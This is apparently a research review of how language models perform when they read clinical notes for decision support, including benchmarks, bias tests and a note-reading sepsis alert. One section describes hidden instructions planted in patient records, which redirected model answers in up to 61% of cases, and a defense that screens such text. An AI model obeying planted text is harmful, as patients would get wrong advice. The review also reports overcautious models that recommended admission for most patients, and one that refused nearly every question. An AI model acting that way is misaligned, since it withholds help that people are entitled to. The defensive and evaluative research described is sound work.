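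The data contained only codes and no free-text notes, so the study cannot show how well a model reads notes. It shows what a model does with the same data that a rule would use. Notes might have prevented some of the failures, especially those in the second row of the table. They might have recorded why the 80-year-old stopped her heart drugs, or that she and her doctor had agreed to concentrate on comfort. They would not have corrected the software's mistake about the isosorbide brand or its failure to taper amitriptyline. The clinician also saw only the codes, so a doctor who had read the notes might have rejected some of the advice that counted as correct.

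### Diagnoses from emergency notes

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested models on real notes from 76 randomly selected patients in the emergency department of a Boston hospital. They gave OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians the text available at three points in each visit. Two other physicians, who did not know who had written which answer, compared the proposed diagnoses with the final one. The table gives the share of patients for whom the proposed diagnoses included the correct one or one very close to it.

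| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, when a nurse judges how urgent the case is | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

In a test on 76 patients, o1 was ahead of the better of two physicians by nine patients at triage, eight at the emergency doctor's assessment and two at admission. Newer models have since done better than o1.

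The 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* describes the text that o1 and the physicians were given at each stage. At triage it consisted of the nurse's note, vital signs and a few details such as age and main complaint. Later stages added the doctors' histories, examinations and reasoning, and the admission text included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. By admission, o1 and the physicians may partly have been repeating a colleague's diagnosis, so the triage result is the best evidence that the model can work out a diagnosis from sparse notes.

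The hospital had admitted every patient in the test, so the sample left out some of the hardest patients to judge, those whom a doctor had sent home with a dangerous condition. The two physicians also couldn't examine or question the patients. Adam Rodman, a senior author, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". But Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model gave blinded second opinions and did not make decisions in real time or manage patients.

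A newer system, MIRA, also orders tests and writes treatment plans. MIRA's developers tested it on more than 500 emergency cases from a public database, with another AI program playing the patient, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, object that the simulated patient's history came from discharge summaries, which tend to include the details that turned out to matter. *EarlyDx* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids simulated patients by using records from the time of admission.

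### Codes, notes or both

Brodeur and colleagues always gave the model the notes, so their results can't show how much the notes helped. Other researchers measure this by predicting an outcome, such as death or readmission, with and without the notes.

The gains from using notes vary widely. A study summarized in *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) tested models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.704 for a model that used only structured data and 0.727 for one that also used discharge summaries. The second model also used a different method of comparing similar patients, so the notes may not account for all of the improvement.

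*Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025) reports similar gains in AUC from adding physicians' notes, about 2.3% for predicting death and 3.0% for readmission. It attributes the larger gain for readmission to the notes' mentions of behavior and discharge arrangements, which codes rarely capture. The gain was much larger in *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes* (2026), where models that used the notes generally had an AUC about 0.1 higher. This may be because the notes were informative or because the other data were limited. In the stroke registry, the gain almost disappeared once the model had a recent severity score.

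These gains come from models trained on past patients' outcomes. General-purpose language models, which have no such training, do worse. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026) used French notes and structured data to predict deaths among heart failure patients. Trained models that combined the two sources predicted better, while generative language models performed poorly. The language models did best with text alone and were inconsistent when given structured data. GPT-4 also failed to beat conventional AI tools at diagnosing dementia from structured data, in a study that Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) cite in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*.

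One likely reason is that a trained model learns from thousands of local patients how much each laboratory value adds to the risk, while a general language model has to estimate this without that training. A hospital that wants a risk score may therefore do better by using a language model to extract facts from the notes and feeding them into a conventional model, as the stroke researchers did.

Some published claims about notes are not based on data. In *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes*, Wu, Xi and colleagues (2025) present tables in which models that read text beat models that use structured data, but they describe these results as hypothetical.

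### Too much care and too little

When researchers first asked language models for decisions about real emergency patients, the models recommended too much care. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the history and examination from emergency notes in San Francisco. They asked whether each patient needed admission, a scan or antibiotics, and compared the answers with what the doctors had done. In a sample of 10,000 visits, half of which had ended in admission, GPT-4 recommended admission for 88% of patients and GPT-3.5 for 96%. Telling GPT-4 to suggest admission only if "absolutely required" raised its specificity from 24% to 40%.

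The researchers also sampled 1,000 visits with the usual mix of patients and had a resident (a doctor in specialist training) answer the same questions. The ranges show how accuracy varied with the wording of the instructions.

| Decision | Resident | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 83% | 43–58% | 29–53% |
| Scan | 79% | 74% | 68–71% |
| Antibiotics | 78% | 83% | 35–43% |

GPT-4 was overcautious about some decisions but not about antibiotics. In the larger sample, it recommended them for only 50% to 63% of the patients who had received them.

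Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with the urgency levels that doctors had assigned to 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best two matched the doctors in 61.7% of cases. Their weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.47. GPT-5 Instant, a faster version, did much worse. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which used written scenarios, most models were about as accurate as physicians, but several recommended self-care much less often. Stronger models have been released since both tests and may behave differently.

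Models can also recommend too little. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from written consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question and the specialist answers without seeing the patient. They chose 100 cases in ten specialties and changed details to keep the patients from being identified. They compiled 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends an action rated 3 or below, and an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or above. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the most extreme rating.

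In the 2026 version of the study, the researchers tested 20 language models and four commercial tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the four commercial tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

In the researchers' example, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the drug and urgently referring her to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised another infusion with precautions.

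Omissions are hard for a doctor to notice, because an incomplete answer can look complete. However, the benchmark may overstate them, because the language model that graded the answers often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect a short answer to cover.

NOHARM does not test how well models read notes, because the doctor who wrote each question had already selected the relevant facts, and the researchers added details where the case was unclear. A model working from the whole record would have to find those facts itself, so it could make omissions more often.

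Wu and colleagues also had 101 generalist physicians answer some of the cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their answers modestly, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had given them. Adding all of those recommendations to their own plans would have raised their scores above the model's.

### Imperfect yardsticks

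High scores on medical exams are weak evidence that a model gives good advice. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and list the correct answer among the options. The English medication researchers cite an experiment that replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", which lowered one model's accuracy from 85% to 60%. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review that found only 5% of 519 evaluations of medical language models used data from real patients.

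Tests that use written cases with open-ended answers can also mislead. On five management cases in Brodeur and colleagues' study, an early version of o1 had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science* by allenlimd, argues that the study's scoring rewarded long lists of actions without penalizing unnecessary tests. NOHARM's scoring does penalize inappropriate actions, though its reviewers were told to ignore costs.

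Agreement with the treating doctor has different weaknesses. Williams and colleagues point out that the doctor may have known things that were not in the text, such as a later scan result, the patient's wishes or the number of free beds. The resident who read the same notes agreed with the actual decisions only 78% to 83% of the time. The doctor may also have been wrong. GPT-4 agreed with the antibiotic decisions more often than the resident did, but that does not prove it would prescribe better.

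Decision support is most useful when the doctor is about to make a mistake, yet this measure counts every justified disagreement with the doctor as a model error. A more relevant test is whether the model can find cases where the doctor was wrong. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* tested models on finding missed diagnoses in emergency charts. Among 97 patients who had moved from a ward to intensive care, GPT-5 had the highest AUC, 0.82. Reviewers could have skipped 43 of the 97 charts and still found 80% of the missed diagnoses. Sensitivity ranged from 5.6% for GPT-5 mini to 55.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, and there must have been about 18 positive cases.

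A panel of experts is usually a better standard, but experts also disagree. Physicians in the missed-diagnosis study agreed with each other on 77% to 93% of cases. Brodeur and colleagues' two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the emergency diagnoses and settled their differences by discussion. Records of past reviews are no substitute for a panel. Before recruiting a clinician, the English researchers compared medication reviews coded as finding a problem with reviews coded as finding none. Doctors changed the patient's drugs within three months in 30.8% of the first group and 30.2% of the second, so the code was almost no help in determining whether there had been a problem.

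### The dispute over autonomous use

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that language models are not yet safe for "autonomous clinical decision support". Despite the paper's broad title, they limit their argument to software that assesses new patients with little or no clinician involvement, and they explicitly exclude tools that assist clinicians. Eight of the thirteen authors list an affiliation with the company Atman Labs.

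Sivanathan and colleagues are mainly concerned about missing information. In their example, a 41-year-old woman tells a triage program that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, which suggests bleeding around the brain. A doctor would ask about this, but the program doesn't, and it advises routine follow-up. They also cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models received progressively less of the patient's history. With the complete history, a model recognized in 5.2% of cases that it could not yet decide. With only 20% of the history, the share rose to just 13.8%.

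They also cite a randomized study of 1,298 members of the public. In it, three models working alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of written scenarios, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the scenarios to them in conversation.

Their other objection is that successful trials leave out difficult patients. In a study of autonomous primary care, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 consultations where the software's confidence exceeded a threshold, and in 87.0% of the rest. The study excluded patients with several unrelated complaints or no reasonably definite diagnosis.

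Wu and colleagues offer the best reply, which is to compare the models with the alternative. They scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing in every NOHARM case, which would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of the cases. Every model they tested did better. Where patients wait months for a specialist, refusing to use a model could do more harm than using an imperfect one. But doing nothing is a weak comparison, since most patients have at least a generalist. The leading models also did better than generalists, although only on written questions that a doctor had already prepared.

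Some of Sivanathan and colleagues' criticism of the emergency study is also mistaken. They quote Brodeur and colleagues' remark that clinicians had to curate and "clean up" cases as if it described the emergency records, but it was about existing benchmarks, including several of the study's written cases. The emergency text came directly from the hospital's records. The finding that o1 was no better than physicians at listing dangerous diagnoses also came from teaching cases. But Sivanathan and colleagues are right that the study did not test whether a model can take a history, because clinicians had written the emergency notes.

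Sivanathan and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which rewards models for likely text and helpful answers and so, they argue, gives no special weight to a missed catastrophe. But the older models in San Francisco made the opposite error and recommended admitting almost everyone. Models can also ask better questions when developers design them to. In a randomized study of 13,917 people that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, AI agents that conducted a systematic interview produced more accurate lists of diagnoses than clinicians who worked from the same dialogue. The study covered everyday symptoms, so it does not show that such agents catch rare emergencies.

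Two of the newest systems, MIRA and Google's AMIE, did well with simulated patients, but the experts behind them say that neither is ready for real medicine, according to The Next Web.

The argument about missing information also applies to software that reads records for a doctor, because notes leave out much of what patients say. In the English study, the software's most common failure, seen in 42 patients, was recommending action without first gathering more information. The researchers had told the software to be decisive and given it no way to ask questions, so a different design might do better. Sivanathan and colleagues propose a test that removes facts from simulated histories and checks whether the model asks for them, postpones its decision or sends the patient for urgent care. Researchers could do the same with real records, for example by deleting the one note that mentions a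 drug reaction.

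## Experiments with false, biased or altered notes

Deleting a fact from a record tests whether a model notices that something is missing. Researchers have more often added a false statement or reworded a true one. In both cases they change one thing in a real or realistic text and compare the model's answers to the two versions.

Suppose an experimenter adds "liver failure, avoid statins" to the progress note of the invented woman with diabetes, whose liver tests are normal. Good advice would point out the contradiction. If the experimenter instead misspells a few words or calls her a difficult patient, the advice should stay the same because her medical needs have not changed.

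### A false recommendation in a discharge summary

The largest experiment with planted falsehoods appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system that led the work, describes three kinds of material: real discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added to each, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases that physicians wrote. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. The press release reports tests of nine models with more than a million prompts. The journal's commentary, as reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, as do other accounts.

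In the neutral version of the test, the researchers asked the model whether a text contained medically incorrect information. Henry Miller reports in Science-Based Medicine that the models accepted the false claim 32% of the time. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports an acceptance rate of 46.1% for the discharge summaries but 8.9% for the Reddit myths.

Eyal Klang, a senior author, concludes that these models respond more to how a claim is written than to whether it is correct. The gap of 37 percentage points is limited evidence for this, because the claims differed in content as well as style. Reddit myths are often well known, and a model's training text may include articles that debunk them, while the advice about cold milk is obscure and sounds harmless. The models also rejected most of the false claims in the physician-written cases, so clinical language alone probably doesn't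 explain the result.

Rates also varied widely around the average. The sample included models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Alibaba, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *AI Models Believe Medical Misinformation on Social Media*. Across all three sources, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Google's small Gemma-3-4B accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) accepted over 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. But Miller names gpt-oss-20B, a mid-sized OpenAI model, as the least susceptible in practice. Models with extra medical training generally did worse than general-purpose ones. A hospital that chose one of the stronger models could therefore expect a rate well below 46%, and current models are newer than any tested.

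A low acceptance rate doesn't prove good judgment either. The medical model MediPhi accepted 0% of the claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question. Some models reported faulty logic in up to 62% of the neutral prompts, which contained no deliberate fallacy. A system that doubted everything in a note would not be misled by planted errors, but it would be useless for finding out why a patient stopped a drug.

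The researchers also tried ten persuasive framings of each claim. Acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when the framing said a senior clinician endorsed the claim, and to 34% when it warned of dire consequences. Acceptance fell by almost 20 points when the framing said many people believed the claim. The three-point rise from the appeal to authority, which commentators have emphasized, is small next to the differences between models and between sources.

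### Invented findings and warning prompts

In the *Lancet* experiment, the models were told to look for errors. An earlier test by the same group was closer to decision support, in which a model is usually given a record and asked for advice. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases that each contained one invented detail: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a medical condition. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the detail, for example by interpreting the invented test.

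Six models did so in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The preprint version, *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (2025), reports that a prompt designed to prevent such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to give their most probable answer, which removes most of the randomness, made no significant difference. Short cases produced slightly more errors than long ones with the same medical content.

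GPT-4o therefore accepted about one false claim in ten when the researchers asked it to look for errors, but built on more than half of the invented details when they didn't. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the materials differed, but the gap suggests that a model can often recognize a falsehood it would otherwise use. If so, a hospital could gain a lot by adding a separate checking step.

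General safety reminders have a similar but partial effect. In *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026), brief reminders reduced potentially harmful choices in prepared clinical scenarios from 16.6% to 10.1%, and the rate fell in 19 of 20 models. The reminders removed about two fifths of these choices, compared with a third of the elaborations in the earlier test. A hospital can add such a reminder at almost no cost, but it still has to plan for the remaining errors.

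### Conflicting evidence

Notes more often contain a distracting or contradictory sentence than an invented disease. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of one such sentence in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under several conditions. In the "clean" condition, each question came with a short clinician-written explanation that supported the correct answer. The "conflict" condition added one distracting or partly conflicting sentence to the same explanation.

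A radiologist had also marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm if someone acted on them. Choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. If the model kept choosing it when the researchers repeated the question, they called this dangerous overconfidence. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages.

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of all wrong answers |
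|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Clean explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Explanation with a conflicting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Simple retrieval from a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Retrieval in several steps | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |

The conflicting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, but high-risk errors rose by about a third, from 2.6% to 3.5%, or roughly one more dangerous answer for every 110 questions. Wrong answers of every kind rose by about a quarter, from 5.9% to 7.5%, so most of the increase in high-risk errors comes from the overall rise in errors. Wind and colleagues, however, read the increase as a sign that harm rises before accuracy visibly falls.

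The retrieval results give better support to their claim that safety doesn't improve along with accuracy. Multi-step retrieval was more accurate than simple retrieval, but it produced more high-risk errors and a clear increase in dangerous overconfidence. Compared with no retrieval, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points and left dangerous overconfidence unchanged. Across the table, though, accuracy and safety mostly improved together, and high-risk errors made up 40% to 47% of wrong answers in every condition. A hospital should count dangerous errors separately, because a small gain in accuracy can hide a small loss of safety.

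Two common safeguards helped little. One is to ask the same question repeatedly and distrust answers that change. In the conflict condition, stability scores averaged 98.3% for correct answers and 88.3% for high-risk errors, so the dangerous answers were usually stable too. The other is to let several models vote. Without added evidence, all three members of a voting group chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. The models also tended to make high-risk errors on the same questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made one.

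The questions were examination-style, and the clean explanations came from people who knew the answer. Clinics have no such explanations, and a real note contains many stray sentences, not just one. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a mild disturbance under nearly ideal conditions.

### Typing errors and tone

Some changes to a text should have no effect at all. Testing this is harder than it sounds, because a model may give different advice when it reads the same text twice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, corrected for this by running the unaltered text again and subtracting:

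effect of the change = (share of cases where advice differs after the change) − (share where it differs on a rerun)

They used questions that patients had posted on Reddit and cancer cases that GPT-4 had generated, each with a message from the patient. Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, answered the questions. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. The table gives the effects of some of the changes, in percentage points.

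| Change to the text | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Anxious, uncertain wording | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Many of the changes led the models to recommend less care. On average across the nine changes, the share of patients whom a model wrongly told to manage at home rose by 4.1 percentage points. Women fared worse than men. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, for instance, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. When the researchers removed all mention of gender and asked each model to guess it, the advice still differed between patients the model took for men and those it took for women.

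Most of these texts were patients' messages, which are much more informal than clinicians' notes. A further test used texts closer to notes, 1,333 cases that clinicians had written for examinations and teaching. Typing errors lowered diagnostic accuracy on these cases by 7.0 points, and extra spaces lowered it by 8.7. The models tested are now old, and a small language model made some of the changes and sorted the answers, so its errors may have affected the results. Still, notes are full of typing errors and odd spacing, and a model that reads them needs to tolerate both.

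A dramatic tone may be useful information, since a doctor might also worry more about a patient who sounds distressed. *Sense and Sensitivity*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, therefore added physicians for comparison. Ten physicians judged 2,454 versions of the cases, and none saw two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the wording became dramatic.

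The researchers then kept only the cases in which most physicians gave the same advice for both versions, which suggests that the rewording had not changed the medical picture. In these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, Llama 3.3 70B's by 3.5, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but selecting cases this way more or less guaranteed that. MedGemma, a medical model, was the least accurate to begin with but lost only 1.3 points, a stability that a test of accuracy alone would not have measured.

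The changes made models recommend less care in the 2025 study but made them more likely to recommend unnecessary care in the 2026 follow-up. A hospital therefore can't correct for these errors by making its system a little more or less cautious. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which came between the two, also found that models changed their advice with gender and style more than clinicians did.

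### Race, income and character

A clinician's prejudices can also affect how notes describe a patient. Gourabathina and colleagues cite *Write It Like You See It*, a 2022 study by Adam and colleagues, which found that detectable differences in clinical notes by race lead models to make different recommendations. They also cite work that linked a patient's gender to recommendations for more expensive procedures. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes research on whether models treat different kinds of patients differently. The researchers call their study a snapshot of how the models behave, and plan to test whether other prompts reduce the bias.

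A note's wording may matter as much as the patient's race or income. A doctor can write that a woman "refuses" a statin or that she "decided against" one, and the medical facts are the same. To test a system, a hospital could swap such phrases in its own notes, leave the rest unchanged, and compare the advice. It would also need to rerun the unaltered notes, since some differences would arise by chance.

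Advertisements can also influence a model's advice. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Showing the models a clearly labeled advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Patient records seldom contain advertisements, but a system that searches the web for evidence could encounter them.

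### Hidden instructions and a defense

A record can also contain instructions aimed at the model, which may follow them as if they came from its operator. A compromised outside tool or a tampered document could introduce such text. Filters can catch many explicit instructions but are much worse at catching a false clinical opinion that reads like any other sentence in a note.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, propose a defense that doesn't depend on recognizing the planted text. It follows the traditional layout of a clinical note, which separates what the patient reported and what the clinician measured from the clinician's assessment and plan. The defense runs after the system has given its first answer:

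1. A language model labels each sentence of the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. It checks whether any judgment in the record supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, it compares each judgment with the findings and with general medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
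4. It removes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again from what is left.

The researchers tested this on 591 medical examination questions, using single models and teams of models that discuss a case before answering. Without a defense, planted text changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice in 22% to 61% of cases. Teams did not consistently do better than single models, because every member read the same false text. With the defense, the rate fell to between 4% and 7%, and accuracy on unaltered questions changed by no more than 0.4 points.

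The reason it works is consistent with the earlier experiments, where models treated a claim very differently when asked whether it was justified than when they read it as part of the record. When a system had followed planted text, the researchers asked the same model to judge that text against the patient's findings, and it rejected the text in 84% to 89% of cases.

The defense should help with honest mistakes too, such as a copied diagnosis that the current test results contradict. But it accepts the findings as true. In the invented patient's record, the finding "thighs ached on atorvastatin" supports the judgment "statin intolerance", so both would pass. The defense would also need her drug orders, which might be the only record that she later took rosuvastatin without trouble. It could also remove sound judgments. Examination questions state all the relevant findings, but a real note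 may contain a specialist's diagnosis without the evidence behind it, and the defense might discard that diagnosis as unsupported.

### False codes

None of these experiments included a rule-based system, so they can't show that models handle bad records worse than rules do. Nothing written in a note, including typing errors, tone and hidden instructions, can mislead a rule that reads only coded fields, but a false code misleads it every time. If an experimenter added a false penicillin allergy to the coded allergy list, a conventional alert would appear for every later penicillin order, an acceptance rate of 100%. False alerts of this kind already appear in hospitals, because many of their recorded penicillin allergies are wrong.

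A model that reads the whole record could detect that the supposedly allergic patient has taken amoxicillin twice without a reaction. A rule could do the same only if someone had written that check. But a rule uses only a few fields, so most errors in the record can't affect it, while any sentence that a model reads might affect its output. The rule's errors are also repeatable, whereas a model might accept a false sentence on one run and reject it on the next.

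Extraction has some of both weaknesses. A false sentence can become a false code, and then every rule that checks that field will act on it. But the damage is limited to the facts the hospital chose to extract. Hidden text can at worst change one of those codes, whereas in a system that writes its own advice it could change any part of the advice.

### From planted errors to ordinary ones

Planted errors let researchers measure how often a model follows a false statement that it has definitely read. That is only one of the numbers needed to estimate harm:

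share of patients harmed = (share whose notes contain an error that matters) × (share of those errors that the model follows) × (share of the resulting advice that clinicians fail to catch) × (share of uncaught errors that cause harm)

The experiments estimate only how often a model follows a relevant error, not how many patients have one in their notes. If a model follows 46% of relevant errors and 5% of patients have such an error, 230 patients in 10,000 would receive wrong advice before any clinician checked it. If 0.5% have one, 23 would. The true share of patients is unknown, because the Oregon study of copied notes counted errors but not how many could have changed a decision.

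The second term may also differ for ordinary errors. A planted recommendation would usually be wrong for any patient, so a model with enough medical knowledge can reject it. An outdated note that a patient's thighs ache is medically plausible, so medical knowledge alone can't show that it is no longer true of her. A model may therefore follow ordinary errors more often than planted ones. But ordinary errors often conflict with something else in the record, and most of the experiments gave the model a single short text, with nothing to check it against.

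Another difference is that researchers plant a false statement once, while clinicians may copy one through twenty notes, and the repetition might look like confirmation. Adding a sentence also cannot reproduce an omission, the most common error in the Oregon notes.

Naturally occurring errors would make a more realistic test than invented ones. The Oregon study has already produced a set of notes with known mistakes. Researchers could ask a model for advice on each note as written, correct the mistakes, and ask again. The number of patients whose advice changed would measure how much ordinary errors matter.

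## Note-reading systems in hospital use

Some hospitals already run software that reads current patients' notes, including any errors in them. Some of these systems send alerts, and others summarize a record or answer a clinician's questions about it. There is little good evidence on how well they work. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies of AI decision support, including systems that don't read notes. Only eight evaluated the software in live or prospective settings, and most took place at a single center.

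### A sepsis alert that uses notes in borderline cases

Prompt antibiotics improve the chances of patients with sepsis, so many hospitals use software that warns staff early. Most of it works from structured data and raises many false alarms. COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, is one such program, and its developers have added a language model that reads the notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes the result, COMPOSER-LLM, which runs in two emergency departments:

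1. Every hour, COMPOSER calculates a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, other illnesses, age and sex.
2. If the score is above 0.75, the system alerts a nurse, whatever the notes contain. If it is below 0.5, the system does nothing.
3. For scores in between, a language model (Mixtral 8x7B) searches the notes for about fifty signs, such as fever, chest pain or a history of fluid loss. For each sign, a retrieval step selects five passages, and the model answers yes or no with a reason. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.
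4. A calculator uses these answers to rank 19 conditions by likelihood. They are severe sepsis and 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as influenza, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung.
5. The system alerts the nurse if severe sepsis is among the top five and the model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The calculator uses Bayes' theorem, where P(sign | condition) is the share of patients with the condition who have the sign:

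P(condition | signs) = P(condition) × P(sign 1 | condition) × P(sign 2 | condition) × … / P(signs)

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the signs occur independently. Fever and raised inflammatory markers usually occur together, so the calculator counts some evidence twice. The researchers also tuned the probabilities to produce the best alerts, so they are not medical statistics. Shashikumar and Nemati's *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis* lists the values for a simpler version of the system. That version gives a fast heart rate a probability of only 0.05 in sepsis, although it is one of the classic signs.

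In this design the language model extracts facts and a separate program weighs them. When the researchers instead asked the same model directly whether the notes showed sepsis, its sensitivity was 34.4% and its positive predictive value was 35.1%, much worse than the full system's.

Extraction can go wrong too. For one patient with a fever and pain in the side, Mixtral rated blood pressure and heart rate as normal, then listed signs of organ dysfunction, citing low blood pressure and a fast heart rate. The system treats each sign as a separate question, so it can miss such contradictions, even though the correct blood pressure and heart rate are in the coded fields.

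The researchers first tested the system on past records, then ran it in silent mode on current patients from May 1 to June 15, 2024. The simpler version in the table used the notes to judge whether sepsis was likely, without ranking it against other conditions.

| Test | System | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
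| Past records | Simpler version with notes | 72.1% | 31.9% | 0.021 |
| Past records | COMPOSER-LLM | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| Silent mode | COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| Silent mode | Simpler version with notes | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 |
| Silent mode | COMPOSER-LLM | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

The article's abstract describes an evaluation on 2,500 patient visits, 1,746 from late 2023 and 754 from the silent-mode test. The figures in the abstract come from the last three months of 2023. For 20 patients like those in the study, COMPOSER alone would raise a false alarm about every hour and twenty minutes, and COMPOSER-LLM would raise one about every five and three-quarter hours.

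The silent-mode result is more informative because the model read notes that clinicians were still writing. The model's performance did not fall. Reading the notes also took little compute, because the model ran only about ten times a day.

However, the researchers used a stricter test for false alarms than for correct alerts. They counted an alert for a patient with sepsis as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions, but counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. In live use, a patient without sepsis could trigger an alert with severe sepsis ranked third, but the study would apparently not have counted it as a false alarm. The actual positive predictive value is therefore probably below 52.9%. The simpler version did not rank conditions, so its improvement from 22.6% to 31.9% is better evidence of what the notes add.

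The study also included only patients whose score had exceeded 0.5 at least once. This makes the sensitivity look better than it is, because patients with sepsis whose scores stayed low don't count as missed. It also makes the false alarm rate look worse, because it leaves out the many low-risk patients in a normal department who would never trigger an alert.

Two physicians from the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that in 31 (62%) there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection at the time. The abstract says these patients had bacterial infections, which is a stronger claim than the reviewers' judgment supports. Still, a doctor would probably want to know about most of them.

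### After the sepsis alert went live

Clinicians began receiving COMPOSER-LLM's alerts in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the next eight months with the previous twenty, when COMPOSER ran alone. Clinicians selected "no infection suspected" for 25% to 30% of alerts before the change and 18% to 22% after it. The median time to antibiotics was 140 minutes before and 112 minutes after, but the difference could be due to chance.

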